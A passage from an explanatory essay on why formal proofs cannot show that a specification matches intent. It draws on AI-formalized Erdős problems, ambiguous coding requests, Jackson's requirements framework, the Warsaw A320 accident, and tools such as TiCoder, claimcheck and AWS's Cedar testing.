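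The mismatch became known within hours, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion that Nguyễn started on the same forum on 30 November. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The proof seemed irrelevant to the version in the 1996 paper.

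The Lean statement did match a question Erdős had asked in two problem collections published in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder question in mind and miswrote it there. If so, the mistake came before any formalization, and a translator who followed those collections faithfully would have copied it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, an entry in the Lean collection, now states the two versions as separate theorems.

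### Erdős problem 728

Problem 728 concerns factorials. The task is to find whole numbers a, b and n, with a and b each larger than some small fixed fraction of n, such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The gap, a + b − n, must also be larger than a constant times the logarithm of n.

As first stated on the website, the problem had solutions that Erdős and his co-authors cannot have been looking for. The team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, noticed that a and b could be very large. For example, if n = 2, a = 4 and b = 11, then a!·b! = 24·11! divides n!·(a + b − n)! = 2·13! = 312·11!, because 312 = 13 × 24. The same method works for every n.

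Requiring a and b to be at most n doesn't solve the problem, because a and b can both equal n. Both sides are then n!·n!, and the gap is n, which is far larger than log n. According to the website's text, reproduced in *Open-access mathematical research insights*, the authors "no doubt" had in mind a limit slightly below n, such as 99% of n.

Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of Erdős Problem #728 on 4 January 2026. Sothanaphan (2026) recounts in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. People on the Erdős Problems website's forum discussed what Erdős had meant and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version they had agreed on, and by 6 January Aristotle had proved that version.

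For any positive constants C₁ < C₂ and any fraction ε below one half, the final theorem gives infinitely many solutions in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. These limits exclude both kinds of trivial solution. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, the corresponding entry in the Lean collection, says that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended".

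Nobody can be certain what Erdős intended, because he died in 1996. Tao described the spirit of the problem as "reconstructed" by the website's community. The first and second Lean proofs passed the same kind of check, and people had to decide which one answered the question.

### How often this happens with Erdős's problems

A larger trial suggests that such mismatches are common. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran an AI agent on 700 of the problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, not Lean. Mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of its answers:

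| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 did not solve the intended problem. Some problem statements contained copying errors or omissions, either on the website or in Erdős's own writings. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings, and the agent chose the wrong one because nobody had given it the website's conventions. The website copied Erdős's statement of problem 75 accurately, but the statement itself was flawed.

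A misreading often makes a problem much easier, so a solver that fails on most hard problems will succeed mainly on the misread ones. We therefore can't conclude that four-fifths of the problems are misstated. But an AI system trying to prove hundreds of formal statements would select for misstated ones in the same way. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification would not have helped, since an expert still has to decide whether a proved theorem has the intended meaning.

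### Ambiguous requests

A specification can also be wrong because the request had more than one reasonable meaning. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" from a list of whole numbers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user might want one copy of each value, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4. The user might instead want to drop every value that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical AI coding system chooses the first meaning without asking.

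Lahiri writes a postcondition for the second meaning. Every value in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every value that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result. A matching postcondition for the first meaning would require the result to contain the same values as the input, with no value twice. Here is how the two postconditions treat some possible results:

| Result for 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 | Keep one copy of each | Drop repeated values |
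|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | accepted | rejected |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | accepted | rejected |
| 1, 3, 4 | rejected | accepted |
| 4, 3, 1 | rejected | accepted |
| 1, 1, 3, 4 | rejected | accepted |

No result satisfies both postconditions for this list, so a program proved correct for one meaning will give the wrong result to a user who wanted the other. For a list without repeats, such as 1, 2, 3, an ordinary program for either meaning returns the list unchanged, so a user who tries only such lists will not discover the misunderstanding.

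The last row of the table shows a second error. Lahiri's postcondition counts how often each value occurs in the input, but doesn't count how often it occurs in the result, so a program could add a second 1 to the result and still pass. The postconditions also don't specify the order. Under the first meaning, the result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps the first 2, or 1, 3, 2, 4, which keeps the second, and the user may care which. Settling one ambiguity doesn't settle the others, and the user may not have thought about some of them before seeing an example.

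Every formal check in these cases passed or would have passed. Lean accepted a theorem about powers that all equal 1, and it accepted both proofs for problem 728. The 2005 proof about WPA2 is still correct. People found the mismatches by comparing the formal statements with something outside them. Bloom knew what the 1996 paper had asked, and Lowe considered a user who broke the rules. Vanhoef has said he was rereading Wi-Fi code when he noticed the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice.

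## Why can a specification not be proved to match intent?

Every attempt to prove that a specification matches what was intended leads to a regress, although such a proof would be safer than relying on somebody to notice a mismatch.

### The regress

A teacher asks for a program to sort her students' marks. A programmer writes the specification from the earlier sorting example, which requires the output to be in increasing order and to contain each value exactly as often as the input does. Call this specification S. The programmer then tries to prove that S is faithful:

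1. A proof derives formal statements from other formal statements.
2. To prove S faithful, the programmer therefore needs a formal statement of what the teacher wants. Call it I₁.
3. The programmer writes I₁ as "the output is a rearrangement of the input in which no item is greater than any later item", and proves that S and I₁ allow exactly the same outputs. So S is faithful if I₁ is.
4. But is I₁ faithful? To prove that it is, the programmer needs another formal statement of the intent, I₂.
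5. I₂ needs the same proof, and so does every statement after it. Wherever the programmer stops, the last statement has no proof that it is faithful.

The teacher wanted the highest mark first, but S and I₁ both put the lowest first, so they agree and are both wrong. Comparing I₁ with S again, instead of with a new statement, would not help, because statements that agree with one another can all be wrong.

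*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) describes the problem in terms of sets. Let U be the set of programs the user would accept, and ⟦s⟧ the set of programs that meet a specification s. A verifier can check whether a program belongs to ⟦s⟧, but nobody can directly test whether it belongs to U, because U exists only in the user's mind and the user may be unable to read programs. The specification is faithful if ⟦s⟧ = U. It is too weak if ⟦s⟧ contains a program outside U, and too strong if U contains a program outside ⟦s⟧. To prove the two sets equal, someone would have to define U, and that definition would be another specification.

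Councilman and colleagues expect a specification based on a good description to be too weak, because descriptions leave things out. Their example, the request "create a file at /some/path", doesn't mention the file's contents, its owner or who may read it, although the user probably has some of these details in mind.

Because of the regress, no proof can establish that the final formal statement matches the intent, but other kinds of evidence can help. The teacher will notice at once that the order is wrong if the programmer shows her the output 48, 62, 75. Some specifications are also less doubtful than others. A reader can check the three short clauses of the specification for the larger of two numbers in a minute, but nobody could check the French railway's 3,000 pay rates that quickly. The proof in step 3 also helps if the teacher finds I₁ easier to judge than S, because her judgement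 of I₁ then counts for S as well.

Researchers have no settled method for gathering this evidence. In *Specification Engineering*, a report on a September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, Chechik, Kang and colleagues write that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one against a user's intent. The participants disagreed about what a specification is. Some reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others thought nearly anything programmers produce, including code, could count.

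### Smith and the rising moon

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon, which the system's designers had not allowed for. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, concluded that a proof that the system was correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

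According to Smith, a programmer always works from a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the program deals with. A model of traffic may include how long a car takes to cross a junction and how much metal it contains, but not the driver's mood. The programmer writes both the specification and the program in the model's terms, and a proof compares them only with each other. If a model of the sky includes missiles but not the moon, the specification can require an alarm whenever certain radar echoes arrive, and a program that meets it will raise a false alarm when the rising moon produces those echoes.

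The program, however, acts on the world and not on the model. Some traffic lights change when a detector under the road senses metal, and cyclists can have trouble with them because a bicycle contains too little iron. Model theory, a branch of logic, deals with how descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

Adding the moon to the model would prevent that false alarm, but the larger model would still leave things out, since a model that included everything would be too complicated to use. Smith therefore did not accuse the designers of carelessness, and he warned that "there will always be another moon-rise". Unlike Fetzer's later argument, which was about the physical computer that runs a program, Smith's would apply even to a computer that never failed.

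Smith wanted computer scientists to say that these proofs establish "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". His example is a program that splits a number C into factors. Its specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but isn't what the programmer wanted. If the programmer adds that neither number may be 1, a program can still return −1 and −14. Requiring both numbers to be greater than 1 would exclude that answer too, but then no program could meet the specification for C = 7, which has no such factors. The proof succeeds whether or not 1 and 14 are what the programmer wanted, so the programmer finds the mistake by looking at the output and knowing what the program was for.

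Smith still thought such proofs very useful. To construct one, people have to spell out the model on which the program and specification depend, and they often find mistakes while doing so. He also thought that fairly regular subjects, such as warehouse stock and the flight paths of planes approaching an airport, suit models better than less regular ones such as negotiations. His argument shows that a proof cannot establish that its own model is accurate, but it doesn't show how often models fail.

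### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Smith treated the gap between model and world as a single problem. In the 1990s the software engineers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave divided it into parts, some of which a proof can cover. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood basic matters such as what a requirement means. They published their framework in 1997, and Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains it using three kinds of statement:

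- The requirement R is a condition that the customer wants the machine to bring about in the world.
- The domain assumptions W describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. (Jackson calls them E, for environment.)
- The specification S is a condition on the events that the machine shares with the world, such as the signals it receives and sends.

The machine is suitable if

W, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R can be proved from W and S without further knowledge of the world. Jackson compares the difference between W and R to one of grammatical mood. W is in the indicative because it states what is the case, and R is in the optative because it expresses a wish.

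One of Jackson's examples is a lift. Suppose that R requires a rising car to stop within half an inch of the floor. The control program cannot observe the car directly, but it can switch the motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson's assumptions include these two:

- The sensor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor is switched off, a rising car travels another 8 inches and stops.

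S requires the machine to switch the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor and travels another 8 inches, so it stops 0.25 inches below the floor and R holds. A computer could check this proof. But if the brake wears and the car travels 9 inches instead, it stops 0.75 inches above the floor. The program still meets S, and the proof that W and S entail R is still correct, but W is now false. People can discover that only by measuring the lift.

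The words in W and R also need a connection to the world, which Jackson makes with designations. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary taken from Zave and Jackson's 1997 paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a basic formal term means. For instance, Mother(x, y) could stand for "x is the genetic mother of y". Without the word "genetic", readers would not know whether to include stepmothers and adoptive mothers. Programmers can define further terms formally from the designated ones, such as "grandmother" from "mother" and "parent". The regress still applies to the individual words of a specification, because these definitions must end in designations, which Jackson says are necessarily informal.

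Jackson recommends designating only a few terms, each for something people can recognize reliably. "Flight" is a poor choice for an airline's software, because people may disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight or whether two planes can fly the same flight. Take-offs and landings are easier to recognize, and a programmer can define a trip as a take-off and the same plane's next landing. Some uncertainty always remains, and Jackson points out that a claim about the finished system can't be more accurate than the designations it depends on.

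A missing designation contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. An indicator on the control panel showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator only showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of an explicit designation for "the valve is shut" made this mistake easy.

### The Warsaw landing

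On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and a strong tailwind. Because other crews had reported sudden changes in the wind, the pilots approached at a higher speed than usual, as the flight manual instructed. The aircraft had three ways to slow down: reverse thrust from the engines, spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift and increase drag) and wheel brakes. Using reverse thrust or the spoilers' full braking action in the air could cause a crash, so the aircraft's systems allowed them only when certain signs indicated that it was on the ground. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

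| System | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Reverse thrust | The shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed |
| Spoilers | Both shock absorbers are compressed, or the wheels on both main gears are turning at more than 72 knots |
| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | The wheels on both main gears are turning faster than 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculates |

*The A320 Accident in Warsaw* describes the landing as apparently normal and smooth, though somewhat fast. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left wheels touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not work. Reverse thrust and the spoilers came on when the left wheels touched, and the wheel brakes came on about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and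 hit an embankment 90 metres further on, killing one of the pilots and a passenger.

Reverse thrust has the simplest condition, and Jackson's scheme divides the reasoning about it as follows:

| Part | Content | How people can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| R | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway | By asking whether pilots, airlines and regulators want this |
| W | The sensors report both shock absorbers compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway | By observing landings |
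| S | The system makes reverse thrust available exactly when the sensors report both shock absorbers compressed | By proving that the program meets S |
| W, S ⊢ R | If W and S hold, so does R | By proof |

The proof in the last row takes one step, because W lets us replace "the sensors report both shock absorbers compressed" in S with "the aircraft is on the runway". In Warsaw, reverse thrust came on when its condition was met, so proving that the program satisfied S would not have prevented the delay.

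W combines two claims. The first is that the aircraft is on the runway whenever the sensors indicate compression. This claim rules out reverse thrust in the air, and the accident gave no reason to doubt it. The second is that the sensors indicate compression whenever the aircraft is on the runway. This was false for nine seconds, because compressing a shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms and the left one did not bear that load while the left wheels were off the ground.

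Redefining "on the runway" to exclude an aircraft with only its right wheels down would move the mistake from W to R without removing it. W would remain true and the system would meet R, but R would not be what a pilot needs when the runway is running out.

Writing W down would still have been useful, because engineers who see the words "exactly when" can look for exceptions. They might ask what happens if one wheel touches first, or if the wings are still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. Test landings can then show how common these exceptions are, though no number of landings can prove there are no others.

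The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has claimed, in a column that egdaylight quotes, that virtually all accidents involving software result from unsafe requirements. The Warsaw accident fits this claim, but Jackson attributes the failures of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors. A proof that a program meets its specification can rule out errors of that kind.

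### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Logicians have a convincing argument that a formal definition exactly matches at least one informal idea. Georg Kreisel published this argument, now called a squeezing argument, in his 1967 paper "Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs".

Kreisel's argument is about logical validity. A sentence is valid if it is true whatever things it is about and whatever its non-logical words mean. For example, "if there is somebody whom everyone admires, then everyone admires somebody" is valid. The reverse, "if everyone admires somebody, then there is somebody whom everyone admires", is not valid, because it is false if there are only two people and each admires only themselves. The argument covers first-order sentences, in which "all" and "some" refer to individual things and not to properties of things.

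There are two formal notions that might match validity. One is derivability, which means that the sentence has a proof in a standard system of rules. The other is truth in every structure, where a structure consists of a set of things and an interpretation of the sentence's words. It isn't obvious that this second notion is broad enough. A valid sentence has to be true of any things at all, including all the sets there are, and in standard set theory these are too many to form a set. A sentence might conceivably be true in every structure and yet false of the sets taken together. Kreisel's argument excludes this possibility:

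1. Every derivable sentence is valid, because the axioms are valid and the rules never lead from valid sentences to an invalid one.
2. Every valid sentence is true in every structure, because a valid sentence is true whatever it is about.
3. Every first-order sentence that is true in every structure is derivable. This is the completeness theorem, which Gödel published in 1930.

Every derivable sentence is therefore valid, every valid sentence is true in every structure, and every sentence true in every structure is derivable, so the three notions apply to the same sentences.

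Only the third claim is a theorem about formal notions. The first two use "valid" in its informal sense, so people have to accept them by thinking about what the word means. The argument therefore doesn't avoid the regress, but the judgements it requires are much easier than deciding directly whether validity is the same as derivability. Each concerns only one direction of the equivalence, and the theorem then rules out any difference between the informal notion and the formal ones.

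A similar argument works for sorting numbers. The first bound is that repeatedly taking out the smallest remaining number produces a sorted list. The second is that a sorted list must be in increasing order and contain each value as often as the input does. For any given list, only one output meets the second bound, and taking out the smallest number each time produces it, so anyone who accepts both bounds must agree that no other output counts as sorted. The teacher who wanted the highest mark first would reject both bounds, and the theorem would give her no reason to accept them.

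Few requirements allow a squeezing argument like this one. "Remove duplicates" has two reasonable meanings, so it doesn't identify a single notion to squeeze. For a large program, people can usually list some properties it must have and describe some programs they would certainly accept, but many programs outside that description also have the listed properties. A squeezing argument would not have helped in Warsaw either, because W was a claim about how aircraft land and not only about what a word means.

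### Three places to stop

No proof can justify the last formal statement, so people have to accept it for some other reason. They may find it simple enough to judge by reading, see that independent descriptions agree, or rely on the system's record in use.

Astrogator, a system by Councilman and colleagues, checks AI-written programs in Ansible, a language for setting up computers, against a formal query. It relies on the user to confirm that the query expresses what they meant, so the query resembles ordinary language that someone who cannot read Ansible can follow. In a trial on 21 tasks, the system verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure how well Astrogator checks programs against the query, not how often a user would notice that the query itself was wrong.

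Omissions are hard to see when reading a specification. Expert reviewers approved the specification for common elements even though an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri reports that automatic checks in the same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that people had missed. Smith imagines a contract for a refrigerator that keeps its contents between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, uses at most 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. Each clause is easy to read, but none requires the refrigerator to be solid or prohibits it from throwing objects at whoever opens the door. The temperature clause is also too strong, since a good refrigerator would breach it if somebody unplugged it or ran a toaster inside. Even a clear term can mislead a reader who doesn't know its designation. Jackson observes that such readers tend to reinterpret the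 words of a statement that seems false instead of questioning the statement.

If two people write descriptions separately, a slip by one will probably show up as a disagreement. Agreement can be strong evidence that both descriptions capture what was intended. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed very different definitions of what can be calculated by following fixed rules, and Turing proved them equivalent. Many logicians take this as evidence that both captured the informal idea.

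But people can agree because they have made the same mistake. Two teams that both forgot to account for the moon could write matching specifications for a missile warning system, just as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Jackson adds that resolving conflicts between descriptions is not enough to make them clear, because somebody still has to explain which things in the world the formal terms refer to.

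Using a system tests it in the world itself, including everything the model left out. Smith wrote that people usually accept programs because the programs have worked fairly reliably for a long time in the situations they were built for, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. He noted that people judge one another similarly, by whether they are reliable rather than "correct".

A good record may be weak evidence about unusual conditions, however. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had flown 6,721 times. Even if the braking systems had worked perfectly on every landing, by the 3/n rule their failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 2,240, and that limit would apply only to landings under similar conditions. Jackson also warns that a new system can change the world around it. For example, a traffic system may change where people drive and make the assumptions in W false.

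For some systems, a record of successful use is impossible to obtain or comes too late. Smith's example was the American missile defence programme known as Star Wars, which planners expected to need at least 10 million lines of code. Only a nuclear attack could test it fully. Engineers could simulate an attack, but a simulation is also built from a model, so it might omit the same things as the program.

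In 1960, people recognized the false alarm from facts that the system's model left out. Those assessing the threat knew that Khrushchev was in New York, that international tension was not particularly high and that the warning system was new. Smith thought that this left designers with a dilemma. If people can intervene, they may correct such mistakes, but their behaviour is hard to specify formally, so proving anything about the whole system becomes harder. People can also intervene wrongly. The design of Three Mile Island gave operators considerable freedom to act, but their panel showed an open valve as shut.

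## How can a specification be checked against intent?

No proof can show that a specification matches what people intended, but they can compare it with other evidence of what they wanted, such as examples of right answers, the words of the request, a second program, or facts that ought to follow from the specification. If the specification and the evidence conflict, at least one of them is wrong.

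### Examples of right and wrong answers

People who can't read a specification can often say what the answer should be for a particular input. The teacher who wanted the highest mark first could say that 62, 75, 48 should become 75, 62, 48, an answer that the programmer's specification rejects.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, developed two measures based on this idea. Both require a specification and a set of tests, but not a program. Each test pairs an input with a correct output.

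- Correctness: the specification must accept every pair. For an input i, an output o and a postcondition φ, the verifier has to prove the triple {true} x := i; y := o {φ(x, y)}.
- Completeness: a tool alters each right output in up to five ways, for example by dropping an item from a list or adding a few to a number. The score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects.

Correctness alone isn't enough, because the postcondition "true" accepts every pair. It also accepts every altered output, so its completeness score is 0.

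Lahiri tried this on the Dafny contract for finding the common elements of two lists. Reviewers had labelled the contract strong, although returning an empty list always satisfies it. Its first clause requires every value in the result to be in both lists, and its second requires that no value occur twice in the result.

One test uses the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The contract accepts that answer, but it also accepts 4 alone and 5 alone. Its completeness score was 0.6. Changing "if" in the first clause to "if and only if" fixes the contract, because a value must then be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

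| Result | Original contract | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | accepted | accepted |
| 5, 4 | accepted | accepted |
| 6 | rejected | rejected |
| 4 | accepted | rejected |
| (empty list) | accepted | rejected |
| 4, 5, 5 | rejected | rejected |

The contract comes from a collection of 153 problems, and Lahiri's tool could handle 64 of them. With a few exceptions, specifications that reviewers had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below. Most of the exceptions were reviewers' mistakes. One specification they had labelled strong was for finding the largest difference between any two items in a list, but it only required the result to be at least as large as every difference. For the list 2, 5, 9, it would accept 1,000 as well as the correct answer, 7. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriEquivBench* that an earlier analysis found 10% of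 the specifications in this collection were wrong, and that their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

In a few cases, a specification failed the correctness check because the test was wrong. For example, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The check only detects that the specification and the test disagree, and a person has to work out which is wrong.

The completeness score also depends on what the verifier can prove. When the verifier cannot prove a triple, the tool counts the altered output as rejected, but the triple might be true and too hard to prove. Lahiri thinks this is unlikely, because the verifier has already proved an almost identical triple for the right output. Some good specifications fail earlier, when the verifier tries to prove the triple for the right output. For example, to confirm that 97 is prime, the verifier has to consider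 every smaller number that might divide it, and it may not try them all.

A larger problem is that the tests cover only a few inputs. None of the three tests for common elements repeats a value within a list. If the lists are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the user might want the answer 2 or the answer 2, 2. A specification that keeps the repeats would accept and reject the same outputs in the three tests as the repaired contract does, so these tests can't show which specification the user wants.

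### Questions about ambiguous cases

TiCoder is a system that looks for inputs like these and asks the user about them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a program in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It scores each test by dividing the smaller group, those that pass or those that fail, by the larger.
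4. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the program should pass it.
5. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and may then ask about another test.

Suppose there are ten candidate programs for finding common elements. If five return [2, 2] for the lists above and the other five return [2], a test of that input scores 5/5, or 1, because either answer from the user eliminates half of the candidates. A test that nine candidates pass and one fails scores only 1/9, and a test that all ten pass scores 0 because the answer would not separate them. The user ends up with a shorter list of programs and a set of approved tests that serves as a small specification.

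Fakhoury and colleagues tested this approach on 15 people, most of them PhD students and the rest Microsoft staff. Each person did three tasks with three different assistants. For every task, the researchers combined four faulty programs written by a language model with one correct program from a benchmark. Participants had to decide whether any of the five was correct and, if so, which one. One assistant showed all five programs. With the other two, participants first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

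| Assistant | Correct judgements | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether a test should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks for the right output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the rise to 64% is not, nor are the differences in time. Each percentage is based on only about 15 judgements. Participants who answered the questions correctly also had only three or four programs left to choose from, but easier guessing explains little of the improvement, because random guessing would succeed 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with three.

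The researchers chose the tests in advance so that each would expose one or two faulty programs, so the study shows that good questions help people but does not show that TiCoder will find them. They examined that separately on programming benchmarks, using a correct reference program to answer in place of the user. On one benchmark, the share of problems for which GPT-4's top suggestion was correct rose from 67% to 82% after one question, but to only 84% after five. Fakhoury and colleagues call these results an upper bound because real users make mistakes.

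One task in the study led some users to make such a mistake. They had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone asked whether the answer should be 0 agreed, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. A wrong answer makes TiCoder remove the correct program from the user's choices.

TiCoder also cannot detect a misunderstanding that all the candidates share. If a user asks for a program to "remove duplicates", meaning to drop every value that appears more than once, and every candidate instead keeps one copy of each value, no test will separate them, so the user won't be asked about it.

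### Translation back into English

Another approach is to translate the specification back into ordinary language and compare the result with the requirement. Amster and colleagues' tool claimcheck, published in October 2026, uses two language models for this. The first reads the specification, without seeing the requirement, and describes in English what it guarantees. The second compares that description with the requirement and reports either that they match or how they differ.

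For example, one requirement is for a method that removes the front element of an array, but the specification requires the result to contain the first through the second-to-last element. For the array 5, 8, 9, this gives 5, 8 instead of 8, 9. The first model described the result as "all elements except the last one", and the second model disputed the match because the requirement was to remove the front element.

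The first model is not given the requirement because someone who has just read "remove the front element" expects the specification to do that and may overlook a wrong index. When Amster and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the first model the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

The tool was tested on 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal statement. The Dafny pairs came from textbook programs, and the rest from competition mathematics problems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Faulty pairs were made by introducing an error into either the requirement or the formal statement, for instance by negating a theorem or changing a number. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications still pass verification.

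If every edited pair in such a benchmark were faulty and every unedited pair were sound, a model could score well by detecting edits without understanding what the pairs mean. About a third of the pairs (1,029) are therefore controls, in which the edit leaves the meaning unchanged. For example, some controls replace a statement P with "P and true", and others replace it with "not not P". For Dafny and Lean, software proved that each control was equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules of logic that preserve the meaning of any statement.

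Claimcheck was compared with two baselines. In the first, a single model received both the requirement and the formal statement and answered yes or no to whether the two matched. In the second, that model also received claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. Each score below is the average of two percentages: the share of faithful pairs that the system confirmed and the share of faulty pairs that it disputed. A system that always gave the same answer would score 50.

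| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single model with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck gained 8.2 to 9.8 points over the plain baseline and 4.2 to 6.0 over the one with the list. Most of the gain came from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean, the tool actually caught fewer faulty statements than the single model with the list, 88.4% instead of 95.9%. Someone who would rather check many false alarms than miss one bad specification might reasonably prefer the single model there.

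The choice of judge, the model that makes the comparison, mattered at least as much. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges in a version of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formal statement. The two weaker judges gained between 6 and 27 points over the plain baseline. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was already so accurate in a single call with the list that adding the translation step changed its score by less than a point in every language. That single call also scored higher than every claimcheck result in the table above. The researchers did not try Gemini in the version without the formal statement. That version had done better with the original judge, so translation might still help a strong judge when the formal statement is hidden.

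Earlier evidence on translating back is mixed. When the developers of Mathesis, a system for formalizing mathematics, tested the method, it did worse than showing one model both texts, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. The formal statements in that test were a model's own attempts, rather than statements made faulty on purpose. Amster and colleagues' benchmark may also be too easy, since 92% of the faulty statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq are just the negation of the right one. All the statements are also short enough to read at once, unlike the specification of an operating system.

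claimcheck compares a specification with the words of the requirement, not with what the person had in mind. If the teacher asks for a program to "sort the marks", a specification that puts the lowest first matches her words perfectly well.

### A second program

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. In a task-list application, one rule might permit people to do anything with a list they own, and another might forbid interns to create lists. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

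*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers wrote Cedar twice. One version is a Lean model of about 1,700 lines that serves as the specification. They kept it simple so that people could read it. The other is the production program in Rust, which has almost 16,000 lines because it also has to be fast, read rules from text and produce helpful error messages. Proving that the Rust program matched the model would have been too difficult with the tools available, so the developers use differential testing, which runs both versions on automatically generated rules, data and requests and reports any case where the answers differ.

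The generator first defines the kinds of people and things in the application, then creates some, then writes rules and requests about them. Completely random inputs would be almost useless because most rules would refer to people or lists that don't exist, and both versions would just report errors. The tests run daily for six hours on each part of Cedar, and most parts receive millions of inputs. AWS says it does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date.

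By 2024, testing had found 21 bugs. Ten came from differential testing, which compares the Rust and Lean versions. The other eleven came from checking properties of the Rust program directly, such as whether writing a rule out as text and reading it back gives the same rule. Differential testing cannot check the Rust code that reads rules because that code has no counterpart in Lean.

Cedar's documentation calls the Lean model the definition of the "ground truth", so if the Rust program disagrees with the model, the program is normally considered wrong. In another AWS project, disagreements were often due to errors in the specification. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes replacing the engine that decides, more than a billion times a second, whether to allow requests to AWS services. Customers depended on the old engine's behaviour,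 so the new one had to behave the same way. The team worked out a specification from the old code and its documentation, wrote a new engine in Dafny and proved that it met the specification.

During 2023 the team ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared the answers. They started with 0.1% of the requests and raised the share to 100% as mismatches became rarer. Some mismatches occurred because the specification omitted details of the old engine's behavior. The proof could not have revealed these omissions, since the new engine met the specification. The eighth and last version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, roughly as many as the engine handles in 12 days, and went into service in 2024 without incident.

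Few projects have such good evidence of what people want. The old engine could answer any request, whereas the teacher can give only a handful of examples. Even so, the comparison with the old engine would preserve any of its mistakes that nobody had noticed.

### Proofs that two descriptions agree

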